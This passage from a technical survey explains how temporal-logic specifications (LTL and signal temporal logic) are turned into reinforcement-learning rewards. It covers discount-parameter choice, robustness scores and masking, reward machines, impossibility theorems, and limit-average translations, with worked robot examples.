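In the original corridor with the dry floor, the patrol takes about 4.4 steps per round, so n is about 3.4. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.99999, the values Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments, the patrol has a value of about 0.997 at the start of a round. The robot that tosses a coin in the hall takes twice as long per round and has a value of about 0.992. The two values should be close, since both robots satisfy the formula with probability 1. If γ₂ is also 0.99, the ratio is 1, and the patrol's value falls to about 0.23 and the coin-tossing robot's to about half of that. This is the fixed-reward scheme up to a constant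 factor, so the value depends on how quickly the robot completes its rounds.

Their experiments were small by later standards. In one, a robot on a grid had to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one. It moved in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. The shortest route had a 0.2 risk of entering an unsafe cell, and after 100,000 episodes the learned policy took a longer route with no risk. In the other, a robot had to keep checking on a baby, return to its charger, and call an adult if the baby woke up. The LDBA for this formula has 47 states and the product has 940, few enough to store the learned values in a table.

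### Choosing the parameters

Shao and Kwiatkowska tried to say what "close enough to 1" means in numbers. Their scheme contains the two-discount scheme as a special case and lets the reward grow with the number of accepting visits so far, up to a ceiling U, so that a few early visits count for little. In the special case without this growth, U corresponds to 1 − γ₁. Sufficient values are

$$U=\frac{1}{C},\qquad \gamma_2=1-\frac{1}{C\,N+D}.$$

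C is the expected number of accepting visits before a failing run settles, D is the expected number of non-accepting steps before a successful run settles, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that. In one test grid, a corridor of easy accepting cells ends in a trap, and the better route starts with a random gate. There C and D are about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ₂ = 0.95. Learning failed to find the best policy with either U = 0.5 or γ₂ = 0.9. Safer values than necessary, U = 0.01 or γ₂ = 0.995, did not hurt learning.

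The formulas still require C, D and N. For a designer who knows only the number of states |S| and the smallest non-zero transition probability p_min, Shao and Kwiatkowska propose |S|/p_min as an upper bound on C and D, and |S| as an upper bound on N. These bounds are too small for some systems. One example is a robot on a ten-step staircase, where a fair coin decides at each step whether it climbs one step or falls back to the bottom. The bottom is accepting and the top is a dead end. There are 11 states and p_min is 1/2, so the proposed bound on C is 22. But only one attempt in 1,024 reaches the top, so the robot visits the bottom 1,024 times on average before it gets stuck there. With the values of U and γ₂ that follow from the proposed bounds, this policy scores about 0.91, although its satisfaction probability is 0. A bound that holds for every finite system is |S|/p_min^|S|, but for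 the staircase this is more than 22,000, and a reward ceiling of 1/22,000 gives the learner very little signal.

Two years later, the problem was still open in practice. Shao (2025) returns to the same method in the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* and writes that it is unclear how to choose the parameters on which the existing algorithms' optimality guarantees depend.

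## How are rewards built for tasks with deadlines and measured signals?

The discount factors of the previous section have to be close to 1 because the formulas describe runs that never end. A deadline removes the difficulty. Suppose the truth of a formula φ depends only on the first H steps of a run, which makes φ a finitary formula. Let the reward be 1 at step H if φ holds, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward of a policy is then exactly its satisfaction probability. A discount factor γ multiplies this number by a fixed power of γ, which is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. Jothimurugan and colleagues state the result as a theorem: for finite-horizon formulas there is an optimality-preserving translation into rewards. It works for any γ, so nobody needs to know the transition probabilities to choose one. (PAC guarantees for rewards carry over to these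 formulas too.)

A deadline does change the task. In the earlier system with two routes, the quick route reaches the target half the time, and the slow one reaches it with probability 0.01 at each step. The slow route is better for "eventually target". For "target within 50 steps", the slow route succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.39, so the quick route is better. The slow route is better only if the deadline is 70 steps or more.

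### What the learner has to remember

The reward at step H depends on the whole run. Suppose the corridor robot must go to room A and be back in room B within 5 steps. The three-state reward machine of the previous section tracks how much of the errand the robot has done.

The learner also needs to know how much time is left. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot at x = 2 that must reach the region x > 3 before time T. With one step left, it has to move towards the region, but at the start it can move away and still succeed. For the corridor errand, the full state therefore consists of the cell, machine state and step count, which gives 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 states. The best policy needs four successful moves in five steps, which happens with probability 0.92.

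A single step count is awkward for a task with several time limits. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines. Each clock measures the time since its last reset, and a transition of the machine can require, for example, that a clock reads at most 14. In one example, a taxi has to pick up its passenger by such a deadline and earns more reward if it drives slowly. Because timing is part of the task, the learner chooses a delay along with each action. If the clocks tick in whole steps, the product of the environment and the machine stays finite, because all clock values above the largest number in any condition have the same effect. For continuous time, Roy and colleagues either divide time into small steps or restrict the learner to delays very close to whole numbers. The second method often earned more reward on tasks that needed long waits.

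These machines let the designer control precisely how much lateness is penalised. In one example, a robot makes the same three moves in two runs and takes six time units in both, but it spends one of those units waiting where the penalty is low in the first run and where it is high in the second. The returns are 6.4 and 5.1 respectively. The learner maximises this discounted return, so whether it also maximises the chance of meeting a deadline depends on the numbers the designer chose.

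### The robustness value

Many tasks for physical systems concern measured quantities such as distances, speeds and temperatures. Signal temporal logic (STL) builds formulas from inequalities on such quantities and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. For example, "come within 1 metre of the goal in 10 steps and always stay at least 0.5 metres from the obstacle" becomes

$$F_{[0,10]}(1-d_{\text{goal}}\ge 0)\;\wedge\;G_{[0,10]}(d_{\text{obs}}-0.5\ge 0),$$

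where the two d's are the distances to the goal and the obstacle.

A run either satisfies this formula or violates it, but the distances also show by how much. The robustness value ρ expresses this as one number. Its definition follows the structure of the formula:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu\ge 0,\,t)&=\mu(x_t)\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\,t)&=-\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\,t)&=\min\{\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\}\\
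\rho(\varphi\vee\psi,\,t)&=\max\{\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\}\\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t)&=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t)&=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')
\end{aligned}$$

"And" and "always" take the minimum because every part has to hold. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because only one part has to hold.

Suppose the robot's closest approach during the 10 steps is 0.2 metres to the goal and 0.6 metres to the obstacle. The "eventually" part is the largest value of 1 minus the distance to the goal over all steps, which is 0.8. The "always" part is the smallest value of the distance to the obstacle minus 0.5, which is 0.1. The robustness value is min(0.8, 0.1) = 0.1.

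A positive value means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means it does not. The size of the value is a safety margin. With a value of 0.1, the run would still satisfy the formula if a disturbance had shifted the robot by up to 10 centimetres at every step.

### Masking

If the robot in the example had reached the goal, its goal margin would have risen from 0.8 to 1, but the robustness value would still be 0.1. The value would also be 0.1 if the robot had come no closer to the goal than 0.9 metres. As long as the obstacle margin is the smallest, changes in the goal margin don't affect the reward. This effect is known as masking. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call it the shadowing problem and point out that it makes improvements harder to find by exploration. "Always" has the same effect over time, since a robot that brushes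 past the obstacle once gets the same value as one that stays equally close for all ten steps.

If one part of a formula measures a distance in metres and another measures the opening of a gripper on a scale from 0 to 100, the part with the larger numbers can dominate the minimum for most of training, so the designer has to rescale the parts by hand.

One remedy is to replace the minimum and maximum with averages. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, score a conjunction of two parts with values x and y as √((1+x)(1+y)) − 1 if both values are positive. Otherwise, the score is the average of the two values after replacing any positive value with 0. The table applies this rule directly to the margins in the example.

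| Closest to goal (m) | Closest to obstacle (m) | Margins | Robustness value | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 and −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

The averaged score always has the same sign as the robustness value, and in the first three rows it reflects progress towards the goal. But it ranks the first run above the fourth, although the first comes within 10 centimetres of violating the formula and the fourth has a margin of 30 centimetres. Masking also remains in the last row, where a larger goal margin would not change the score while the robot is too close to the obstacle. Over time, the score also favours runs that satisfy a part of the formula at more steps, even where "eventually" requires only one.

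Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted a score for "and" to be sound, meaning that its sign shows whether the formula holds; idempotent, meaning that two parts with the same value ρ give ρ; and smooth, since many learning algorithms follow gradients. No score has all three properties. When the first part is 0 and the second is any positive value, the score must be 0, because it changes sign when the first part does. Its slope in the second direction at (0, 0) is therefore 0, and by symmetry so is its slope in the first. If the score is smooth, its value at (ε, ε) for a tiny ε is then 0 to first order, but idempotence requires it to be ε.

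They therefore settled for a weaker form of smoothness and a property they call shadow-lifting, which means that when all parts have the same non-zero value, improving any one of them must raise the score. The minimum lacks this property, and *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) lists the arithmetic-geometric mean among the scores that have it.

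### A high average is not a high chance of success

In a random system, one policy produces many different runs, and maximising the average robustness value over those runs is not the same as maximising the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle and has two routes. On the narrow route it always passes at 0.6 metres, so the robustness value is 0.1 on every run. On the open route it stays 2.5 metres away on 60 percent of runs, with a value of 2, and skids into the obstacle on the other 40 percent, with a value of −0.5. The open route's average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0, ten times that of the narrow route, but it satisfies the formula on only 60 percent of runs, while the narrow route always satisfies it.

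Averaging inside the formula cannot fix this, because the problem comes from averaging over runs. A reward that depends only on the sign of the robustness value would restore the right ranking but lose information about near misses.

### Q-learning with a robustness reward

Aksaray and colleagues tried both aims. They considered formulas of the form F[0,T] φ or G[0,T] φ, where φ can be evaluated on a short stretch of the run. Their learner's state is the sequence of the last τ system states, just long enough to evaluate φ. An earlier preprint, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015), combined STL with reinforcement learning under unknown dynamics.

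The robustness value of the whole run is then a maximum or minimum over time, whereas Q-learning maximises a sum. To get a sum, they used the approximation

$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_n)\approx\frac1\beta\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\beta x_i},$$

which is never too small and is too large by at most (log n)/β. The reward for an "eventually" formula is e^(βρ) at each step, and for an "always" formula it is −e^(−βρ), where ρ is the robustness value of φ on the recent states. For the satisfaction probability, they replaced ρ by 1 if φ holds and 0 if it does not.

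They also derived a bound on the loss from this approximation, which is about 0.04 in their first test. The proof does not hold for random runs in general, because it assumes that the policy with the highest expected sum also has the highest expected logarithm of the sum. Take the task "visit the region at some step from 0 to 7", with β = 50. Each step inside the region earns e⁵⁰ and every other step earns 1, so the reward effectively counts steps inside the region. A policy that visits for one step in every run earns about e⁵⁰. A policy that stays for four steps in half of its runs and never arrives in the rest earns about 2e⁵⁰ on average. Learning therefore favors the second policy, although it satisfies the task only half as often. The fixed reward for every accepting visit has the same fault.

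In the second test, a robot on a 4 × 4 grid had to visit two regions within every window of two steps, for windows starting at steps 0 to 12. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy trained for satisfaction succeeded on 73.2 percent of 500 test runs, and the one trained for robustness on 93.6 percent. Aksaray and colleagues explain that a run that just misses a region has a better robustness value than one that goes nowhere near it, and this difference guides learning. The satisfaction reward treats the two runs alike, so the learner has to search at random. When training is short, optimizing robustness can therefore produce a policy that satisfies the task more often than optimizing satisfaction directly.

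The drawback of this method is the memory it requires. The grid has 16 cells and 676 sequences of three cells. If the robot had to visit both regions within every window of nine steps, the learner would have to distinguish about 479 million sequences of ten cells.

### Robustness as a reward for robots

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, moved to continuous states and actions. They objected that STL requires a time bound on every operator. A robot learning to put a beer in the fridge needs no deadline for opening the door, and a badly chosen deadline can make the task impossible. Their truncated linear temporal logic applies to finite runs of any length and makes time bounds optional, but keeps the robustness value. The learner receives this value once, at the end of each run.

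Experiments on a simulated three-joint arm compared the robustness reward with hand-made rewards. When the arm had to reach a goal and avoid two obstacles, a carefully tuned distance reward did about as well as the robustness reward. When it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, the robustness reward was clearly better, and a reward given only at goals and obstacles produced no useful policy. These comparisons used the robustness value to measure performance, which favours the method that trained on it.

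A test on a physical robot is free of this bias. A two-armed Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster, releasing it only at the slot. After 80 updates with 10 runs each, about 80 minutes of movement, the robot succeeded in 10 of 10 trials. With a hand-made reward, it never learned when to open the gripper. Li and colleagues think the minimum helps here because it concentrates learning on whichever part of the task is currently the bottleneck, but they had to rescale the gripper's values by hand to get this effect.

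### Reward machines with STL events

Two papers from 2026 avoid long histories by combining STL with reward machines. In Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, the designer draws the machine and writes short STL formulas that trigger its transitions. Because this requires a robustness value before the run has finished, the method uses an interval containing every value the run could still end up with. In the example with the goal and the obstacle, suppose the robot has so far come no closer than 3 metres to the goal and 0.6 metres to the obstacle. Its final robustness could be as low as −2, if it never gets closer to the goal, or as high as 0.1, since its obstacle margin can no longer improve.

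They trained neural policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, to pick up a key and open a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, the average reward was 0.979 with the machine and 0.197 without it, and episodes took 27 steps instead of 926. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and 0.197 is about what one success in five would give. The machine also gives a reward for picking up the key, so part of the gain comes from this reward.

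In another test, a cart balancing a pole had to go to region A, then to region B, and stay there. The designer set the reward at 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. In some training runs, the cart learned to stop after A and keep collecting 2 per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues then added a formula that detects a cart stuck on the left side for 300 steps and ends the episode. With this change, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000, compared with about 800 for the stuck runs. The researchers do not prove that a reward-optimal policy satisfies the original task with the highest probability.

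### From an STL formula to a reward machine

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) constructs the machine from the formula automatically. The method first translates the formula into an alternating timed automaton with one clock. An alternating automaton can branch in two ways. At an "or", only one branch has to succeed, and the learner chooses which, as with the jumps of an LDBA. At an "and", all branches have to succeed, so the automaton splits into copies, each with its own clock.

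The machine's memory is a list of clock values. For each clock value, it stores how much of a total weight of 1 lies in each automaton state. When the automaton splits at an "and", the weight divides equally among the branches. The reward at each step is r times the total weight in accepting states, for a small constant r. Discounting follows the two-discount scheme of the previous section, with γ₁ = 1 − r in accepting states and γ₂ = 1 − r² elsewhere.

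The reward uses the margins but not the robustness value. The machine computes the probability that an inequality would hold if the measurement contained some random noise, rather than deciding whether it holds. A signal well inside a region counts as inside with probability 1, and one exactly on the boundary with probability 0.5.

Their worked example uses the formula "eventually, it is always true that the position is within 1 of the point 4, or returns there within 1 time unit". At the first reading, the learner chooses to commit to the "always" part, and from then on each departure from that range starts a timer. With r = 0.1, the weights change as follows.

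| Position | Time since last reading | Probability inside | Weight committed | Weight on timers | Weight returned in time | Weight too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.7 | – | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At position 3.1, a weight of 0.4 counts as outside. Half of it stays with the "always" requirement, and the other 0.2 starts a timer. At position 5.0, half of the weight on this timer counts as returned, and the remaining 0.1 stays on it. Another 0.4 of the committed weight counts as outside, so a second timer starts with 0.2. At the last reading, the position is well inside the region. The first timer has reached 1.2, so its 0.1 is permanently lost, while the second is at 0.3, so its 0.2 returns in time. Only the committed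 and returned weights earn a reward.

If a policy in the product has an expected return of exactly 1, the largest possible, then it satisfies the formula with probability 1, but the converse does not hold. A return of 1 is hard to reach because it requires the full reward at every step. A run that leaves the region and comes back in time satisfies the formula but loses reward while the timer is running. For "visit one region and then another", the reward is zero until the second visit, so any run that needs time to get there has a return below 1. The theorem does not rank policies with lower returns. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai say that no one knows whether every STL formula has an automaton of this kind for which a stronger result would hold.

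The list can grow without limit because each new departure may need its own timer. In the experiments it held at most 50 entries, and the machine treated any further entries as failures.

The experiments used five simulated systems, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand, and one position signal x from each. The signal had to rise above 3, then fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. A harder version also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to an outer region. The comparison methods trained on the robustness value and used either the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values or a recurrent network as memory. All methods used PPO for 400,000 steps with five random seeds.

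On the easier task, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the other methods everywhere except on one robot arm, where they were competitive. On the harder task, it reached optimal or nearly optimal rates, and the other methods fell far behind. A variant with plain yes-or-no inequalities satisfied the formulas about as often but with smaller margins, so the noise model mainly affects how safely the policy succeeds. The comparison changes the reward and the memory together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The experiments also used a discount factor of 0.99 in all automaton states, which departs from the scheme behind the theorem.

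### Planning a tube in advance

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, reduce the memory to a single clock, so the learner needs to know only the state and the time. Before training, they use an existing method to compute a tube, a region of the state space that moves and changes shape over time. Any run that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. The reward at each step is positive inside the tube, with its maximum at the centre, and negative outside.

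The tube fixes choices before training that a reward machine leaves to the learner. In one test, a spacecraft had to pass through either of two regions on its way to a third, and the tube determined which of the two it used. The controller may therefore miss a better way to satisfy the formula. The robot may also be unable to follow a tube that satisfies the formula.

In simulation, the method worked for a wheeled robot, a cart with a pole and the spacecraft, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour. It also respected limits on the motors' force that an earlier tube-based controller violated on the spacecraft. But because the rewards are summed, good tracking elsewhere can offset a short exit from the tube, and the cart did leave its tube slightly between seconds 10 and 12. Jagabathula and colleagues note that such an exit could mean a collision in a safety-critical setting, and leave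 hard safety guarantees to future work.

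## When does maximising the reward also maximise the chance of satisfying the formula?

The sink scheme and the two-discount scheme work only if a parameter is close enough to 1, and how close depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. Alur and colleagues asked whether any translation from formulas to rewards can do without this knowledge. An optimality-preserving translation uses only the formula and the system's states, actions, initial state and labels to produce a single reward specification. For every transition function P, all policies that are optimal for that reward must also be optimal for the formula. A reward specification therefore fails if, for even one P, some reward-optimal policy is not optimal for the formula.

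### A gamble and a sure thing

In the system with the quick and the slow route, the quick route succeeds half the time, while the slow route always succeeds but leaves its waiting state with probability only ε at each step. Each step in the target earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the quick route has the higher value even though it is less likely to succeed. The obvious remedy is a larger discount factor.

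With γ = 0.99, the quick route is worth 49.5. If ε is 0.1, the slow route is worth about 90, so the reward ranks the two correctly. If ε is 0.001, the slow route is worth only about 9, because the wait lasts 1,000 steps on average and a reward that arrives 1,000 steps late keeps less than a twenty-thousandth of its value. Setting the two formulas from Jothimurugan and colleagues equal shows that the order flips at ε = (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.0101 for γ = 0.99.

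| γ | Quick route | Slow route, ε = 0.1 | Slow route, ε = 0.01 | Slow route, ε = 0.001 | Order flips at ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.111 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 89.9 | 49.3 | 8.9 | 0.0101 |
| 0.999 | 499.5 | 989.1 | 908.1 | 499.3 | 0.0010 |

A designer who knows ε can choose any γ above 1/(1 + ε). Without knowing ε, the designer can't rule out the gamble, because for any γ the learner takes it when ε is small enough.

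### Why a cleverer reward does not help

The reward in this example is crude, but it would not be enough to also reward the robot for each step in the waiting state so that a long wait reduces its return only slightly. A reward large enough to make a very long wait attractive also makes an endless wait attractive. If ε is 0, the robot then waits for ever and never reaches the target.

Alur and colleagues proved that, for the formula "eventually b", there is a set of states, actions and labels for which this conflict makes every reward machine and every discount factor fail under some P. Their system has the same structure as the one above, except that the quick route succeeds with an adjustable probability p. The proof assumes that some reward machine works for all P, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and derives a contradiction in three steps.

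1. Let p = 1 and ε = 0. The quick route now always reaches the target and the slow route never does, so the discounted reward of the quick run must be higher than that of the endless wait, by some margin m.
2. All rewards after step t add up to at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). Choose t large enough to make this at most m/2. Whatever happens after step t is then too little to close the gap.
3. Raise ε slightly above 0, so that a robot on the slow route is almost certainly still waiting at step t, and lower p slightly below 1. The quick route still has the higher expected reward. But it now reaches the target with probability p, and the slow route reaches it with probability 1.

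For the reward of 1 per step in the target and γ = 0.99, the margin m is 99, and t = 70 is enough. With ε = 0.0001, the robot is still waiting after 70 steps with probability 0.993, so the slow route is worth at most about 50 (its true value is about 1). A quick route with p = 0.9 is worth 89.

The proof does not require the reward machine to be finite, so the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the whole history of the run. The proof also works if the discount factor varies from state to state, as long as the largest one is below 1. Alur and colleagues add that, with a small modification, it works for safety formulas.

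This happens because a policy's discounted value changes continuously with the transition probabilities, while its satisfaction probability can jump. The slow route's satisfaction probability is 1 for every positive ε but 0 at ε = 0.

### Rewards averaged over the long run

Alur and colleagues prove that, for reachability and safety formulas, maximising a suitable limit-average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. For "eventually b", a reward machine with two states is enough. It emits 0 until the label b appears and 1 at every step from then on. A run that reaches b has a long-run average of 1, no matter how late it arrives, and any other run has an average of 0. A policy's expected average is therefore exactly its satisfaction probability, for every P. For a safety formula, the machine emits 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards.

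Formulas about recurrence, such as "infinitely often b", are harder. Suppose a reward machine emits 1 whenever b holds, and the agent has two actions. The first leads with probability 1/2 to a state where b holds at every step, and otherwise to a state from which b never holds again. The second leads to a loop in which b holds at every hundredth step. The first action has the higher expected average reward, 0.5 against 0.01, but it satisfies the formula with probability only 1/2, while the second satisfies it with probability 1. A machine with more memory could fix this example by emitting 1 for a hundred steps after each b, but the average would be 0.01 again in a loop where b holds at every ten-thousandth step.

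According to a second theorem of Alur and colleagues, this happens to every finite reward machine that reads only labels. Such a machine must eventually repeat a cycle of states if it reads b at every step, and also if it never reads b. Every cycle of the first kind must have a higher average reward than every cycle of the second kind, since otherwise maximising the reward could violate the formula in a system that offers a choice between the two. Because there are finitely many cycles, there is a smallest difference d in average reward between the two kinds.

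The next step is to dilute b. Take a group of machine states that the machine cannot leave once it has entered. Reading no b's, the machine returns to some state u after k steps. From u, let it read one b. As it cannot leave the group, some sequence of labels brings it back to u, after k′ steps in all. Now repeat the cycle without b m times, then the loop with the b once, and so on for ever. In this run b holds infinitely often, but its average exceeds that of the cycle without b by at most

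$$\frac{k'}{mk+k'},$$

which falls below d/2 when m is large. A system can offer this diluted run with certainty, alongside a run in which b holds at every step, with probability slightly below 1. The second option earns the higher average, although the first has the higher satisfaction probability.

### Letting the machine read states and actions

The dilution argument assumes that the same machine must work for systems of every size, including those in which b is rarer than the machine can count. Alur and colleagues noted that it does not rule out a translation that builds a different machine for each set of states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives such a translation for every omega-regular objective. The two theorems are consistent because a machine that reads states and actions can recognise a loop containing b, however long, and emit a reward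 of 1 at every step of it.

The construction is easier to follow if we assume at first that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. It starts with the product of the system and a deterministic Rabin automaton. An end component is a set of product states, with some allowed actions in each, such that the allowed actions never lead out of the set and can lead from any state in it to any other. With probability 1, a run eventually settles in an end component and uses all of its allowed actions infinitely often. The run is accepting if this component contains a good state of some Rabin pair and none of that pair's bad states.

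An agent that earns a reward of 1 in every state of an accepting end component can maximise its reward without satisfying the formula. For example, consider a robot that can stay at home or make a trip to b and come back, with the formula "infinitely often b". Home and b together form an accepting end component, so a robot that never leaves home would earn 1 at every step without ever visiting b.

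The translation therefore uses simple accepting end components, which allow exactly one action per state. Every accepting end component contains a simple one, which can be found by removing surplus actions one at a time. The designer lists simple components, at most one per product state. If a state appears in several, the first one on the list determines its prescribed action. The machine emits 1 at each step in a listed state. If the robot departs from the prescribed action there, the machine moves to a sink and emits 0 forever.

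In the corridor with its dry floor, the five pairs that a patrolling robot can visit form such a component, with the actions in the earlier table. A robot that follows the table has an average of 1. One that tosses a coin in the hall also patrols with probability 1, but its average is 0, because sooner or later it turns the wrong way. So the reward can be far below a policy's satisfaction probability. The proof needs only two facts:

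- No policy has an average above its satisfaction probability.
- For every policy there is another whose average is at least the first one's satisfaction probability. It copies the first policy until it reaches a listed state, and then takes the prescribed actions.

The best average therefore equals the best satisfaction probability, and any policy that achieves this average satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. The same facts imply that a policy whose average is within 0.01 of the best also has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the best.

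When the possible transitions are unknown, the machine stores the transitions observed so far and makes the list as if this set were complete. It also has a flag, which turns off and stops the reward if the agent departs from the prescribed action along a transition already in the set. The flag turns on again when the agent discovers a new transition.

Suppose the corridor robot completes its first round without slipping. The machine has emitted 0 so far, but the set now contains a full round, so it starts emitting 1. In the next round the wheels slip as the robot leaves room B, which leads to a pair the machine has not recorded. The known round no longer counts as a component, since one of its actions can lead out of it, and the reward is 0 until the robot has moved on to the hall. The machine can reward a false component only temporarily, because a robot that keeps repeating the same actions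 will, with probability 1, encounter all of their possible outcomes, including any that lead out.

The drawback is that the machine can be very large. If the possible transitions are known, it needs only the automaton's states and a sink, four in total for the corridor. Otherwise, it needs a separate state for each set of transitions. The corridor's product has 12 pairs, 2 actions and 4 possible next cells, which gives 96 conceivable transitions and about 8 × 10²⁸ sets of them. A program can store just the current set, but a learner that keeps one table entry per state and action does not carry over what it learned under one set to the next.

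### Learning with the translated reward

The usual algorithms for maximising a limit-average reward assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, but this often fails in the translated systems. In the petrol station task, for example, a car that has visited the station twice can never return to a state in which it has visited only once. The same 2024 paper therefore proposes solving a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, an existing algorithm solves the problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k to within 1/k of the optimum, with a probability of failure of at most 1/k².

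This works because, in a finite system, a single policy is optimal for all γ above some threshold, and such a policy also has the best long-run average. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and after some round every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. In the example with the quick and the slow route, with a reward of 1 per step in the target and ε = 0.001, the discounted reward ranks the routes correctly from round 1,002 on. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns a single discount factor fixed in advance. However, the algorithm cannot determine whether it has passed the round after which all its policies are optimal.

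Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that nobody has implemented this method, and that a sequence of discount factors gives no insight into when the optimal policy appears. Their algorithm for reachability formulas uses no rewards. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. It then simulates the system often enough that, if the assumption holds, its policy is within 1/2ᵏ of optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. To find the policy, it computes lower and upper bounds on the chance of reaching the target from each state. Before computing these bounds, it merges each loop in which the robot could circulate for ever into a single state, because the upper bounds there could otherwise stay at 1.

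Eventually the guess is correct and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best deterministic memoryless policies and the next best. From then on, a nearly optimal policy is exactly optimal. In the example with ε = 0.001, the guess is correct from stage 10, since 1/1,024 is less than 0.001, and the gap of 1/2 between the two routes matters only in the first stage. The learner doesn't know these stages either, but they depend on properties of the system. The method is also relevant to the rest of LTL, because the set of states in a product MDP from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, and the remaining problem is to reach this set.

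### Systems that nobody resets

All these algorithms assume that the learner can start again from the initial state whenever it likes. A machine that runs a chemical plant has only one long run. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, give a limit-average translation for this setting, under three assumptions:

- The system is communicating, which means that from every state some policy can reach every other state.
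- The formula is an absolute-liveness property. It can be true, and it stays true of a run if one adds any finite stretch to the beginning.
- The automaton is good for MDPs.

The patrol formula and "eventually goal" are absolute-liveness properties, but "always avoid the obstacle" is not, because one collision at the start makes it false. The corridor does not qualify even for the patrol formula, because a robot that falls into the stairwell cannot get out, but it would qualify if the stairwell were removed.

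These assumptions remove the conflict between a gamble and a sure success. In a communicating system, the maximum probability of satisfying an absolute-liveness formula is either 0 or 1. Early mistakes do no lasting damage, so if any policy has a positive chance of success, some policy succeeds with probability 1.

The remaining trouble comes from the automaton. For "eventually always a, or eventually always not a", it has to commit to one of the two and can never change its mind, so the product is not communicating even if the system is. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton, but not the system, to its initial state. The reward is 1 for an accepting transition, a negative number c for a reset, and 0 otherwise. Their learning algorithm is differential Q-learning, which replaces the discount factor with a running estimate r̄ of the average reward:

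$$\delta = r-\bar r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta,\qquad \bar r\leftarrow \bar r+\eta\,\alpha\,\delta.$$

Without a penalty, a policy could collect rewards by repeatedly resetting the automaton and never satisfy the formula. Suppose every memoryless policy on the product that keeps resetting does so at least once in 200 steps on average. If the penalty c is below −200, all these policies have a negative average reward, while a policy that never resets has an average of at least 0. A reward-optimal policy therefore resets only finitely often. If its average is positive, it keeps making accepting transitions after its last reset, and the part of the run before that reset does not affect whether an absolute-liveness formula is satisfied. The safe value of c depends on the unknown system, so the designer must again guess a parameter, although this method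 has no discount factor.

The theorem covers only memoryless policies on the product. For "eventually always a", a robot with memory could stay at a for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, then three, and so on. It would earn the same long-run average reward as a robot that stays at a forever, but it would violate the formula. If the system has states the robot can visit only for a limited time, the method still works when adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether a run satisfies the formula, as is true of the patrol formula.

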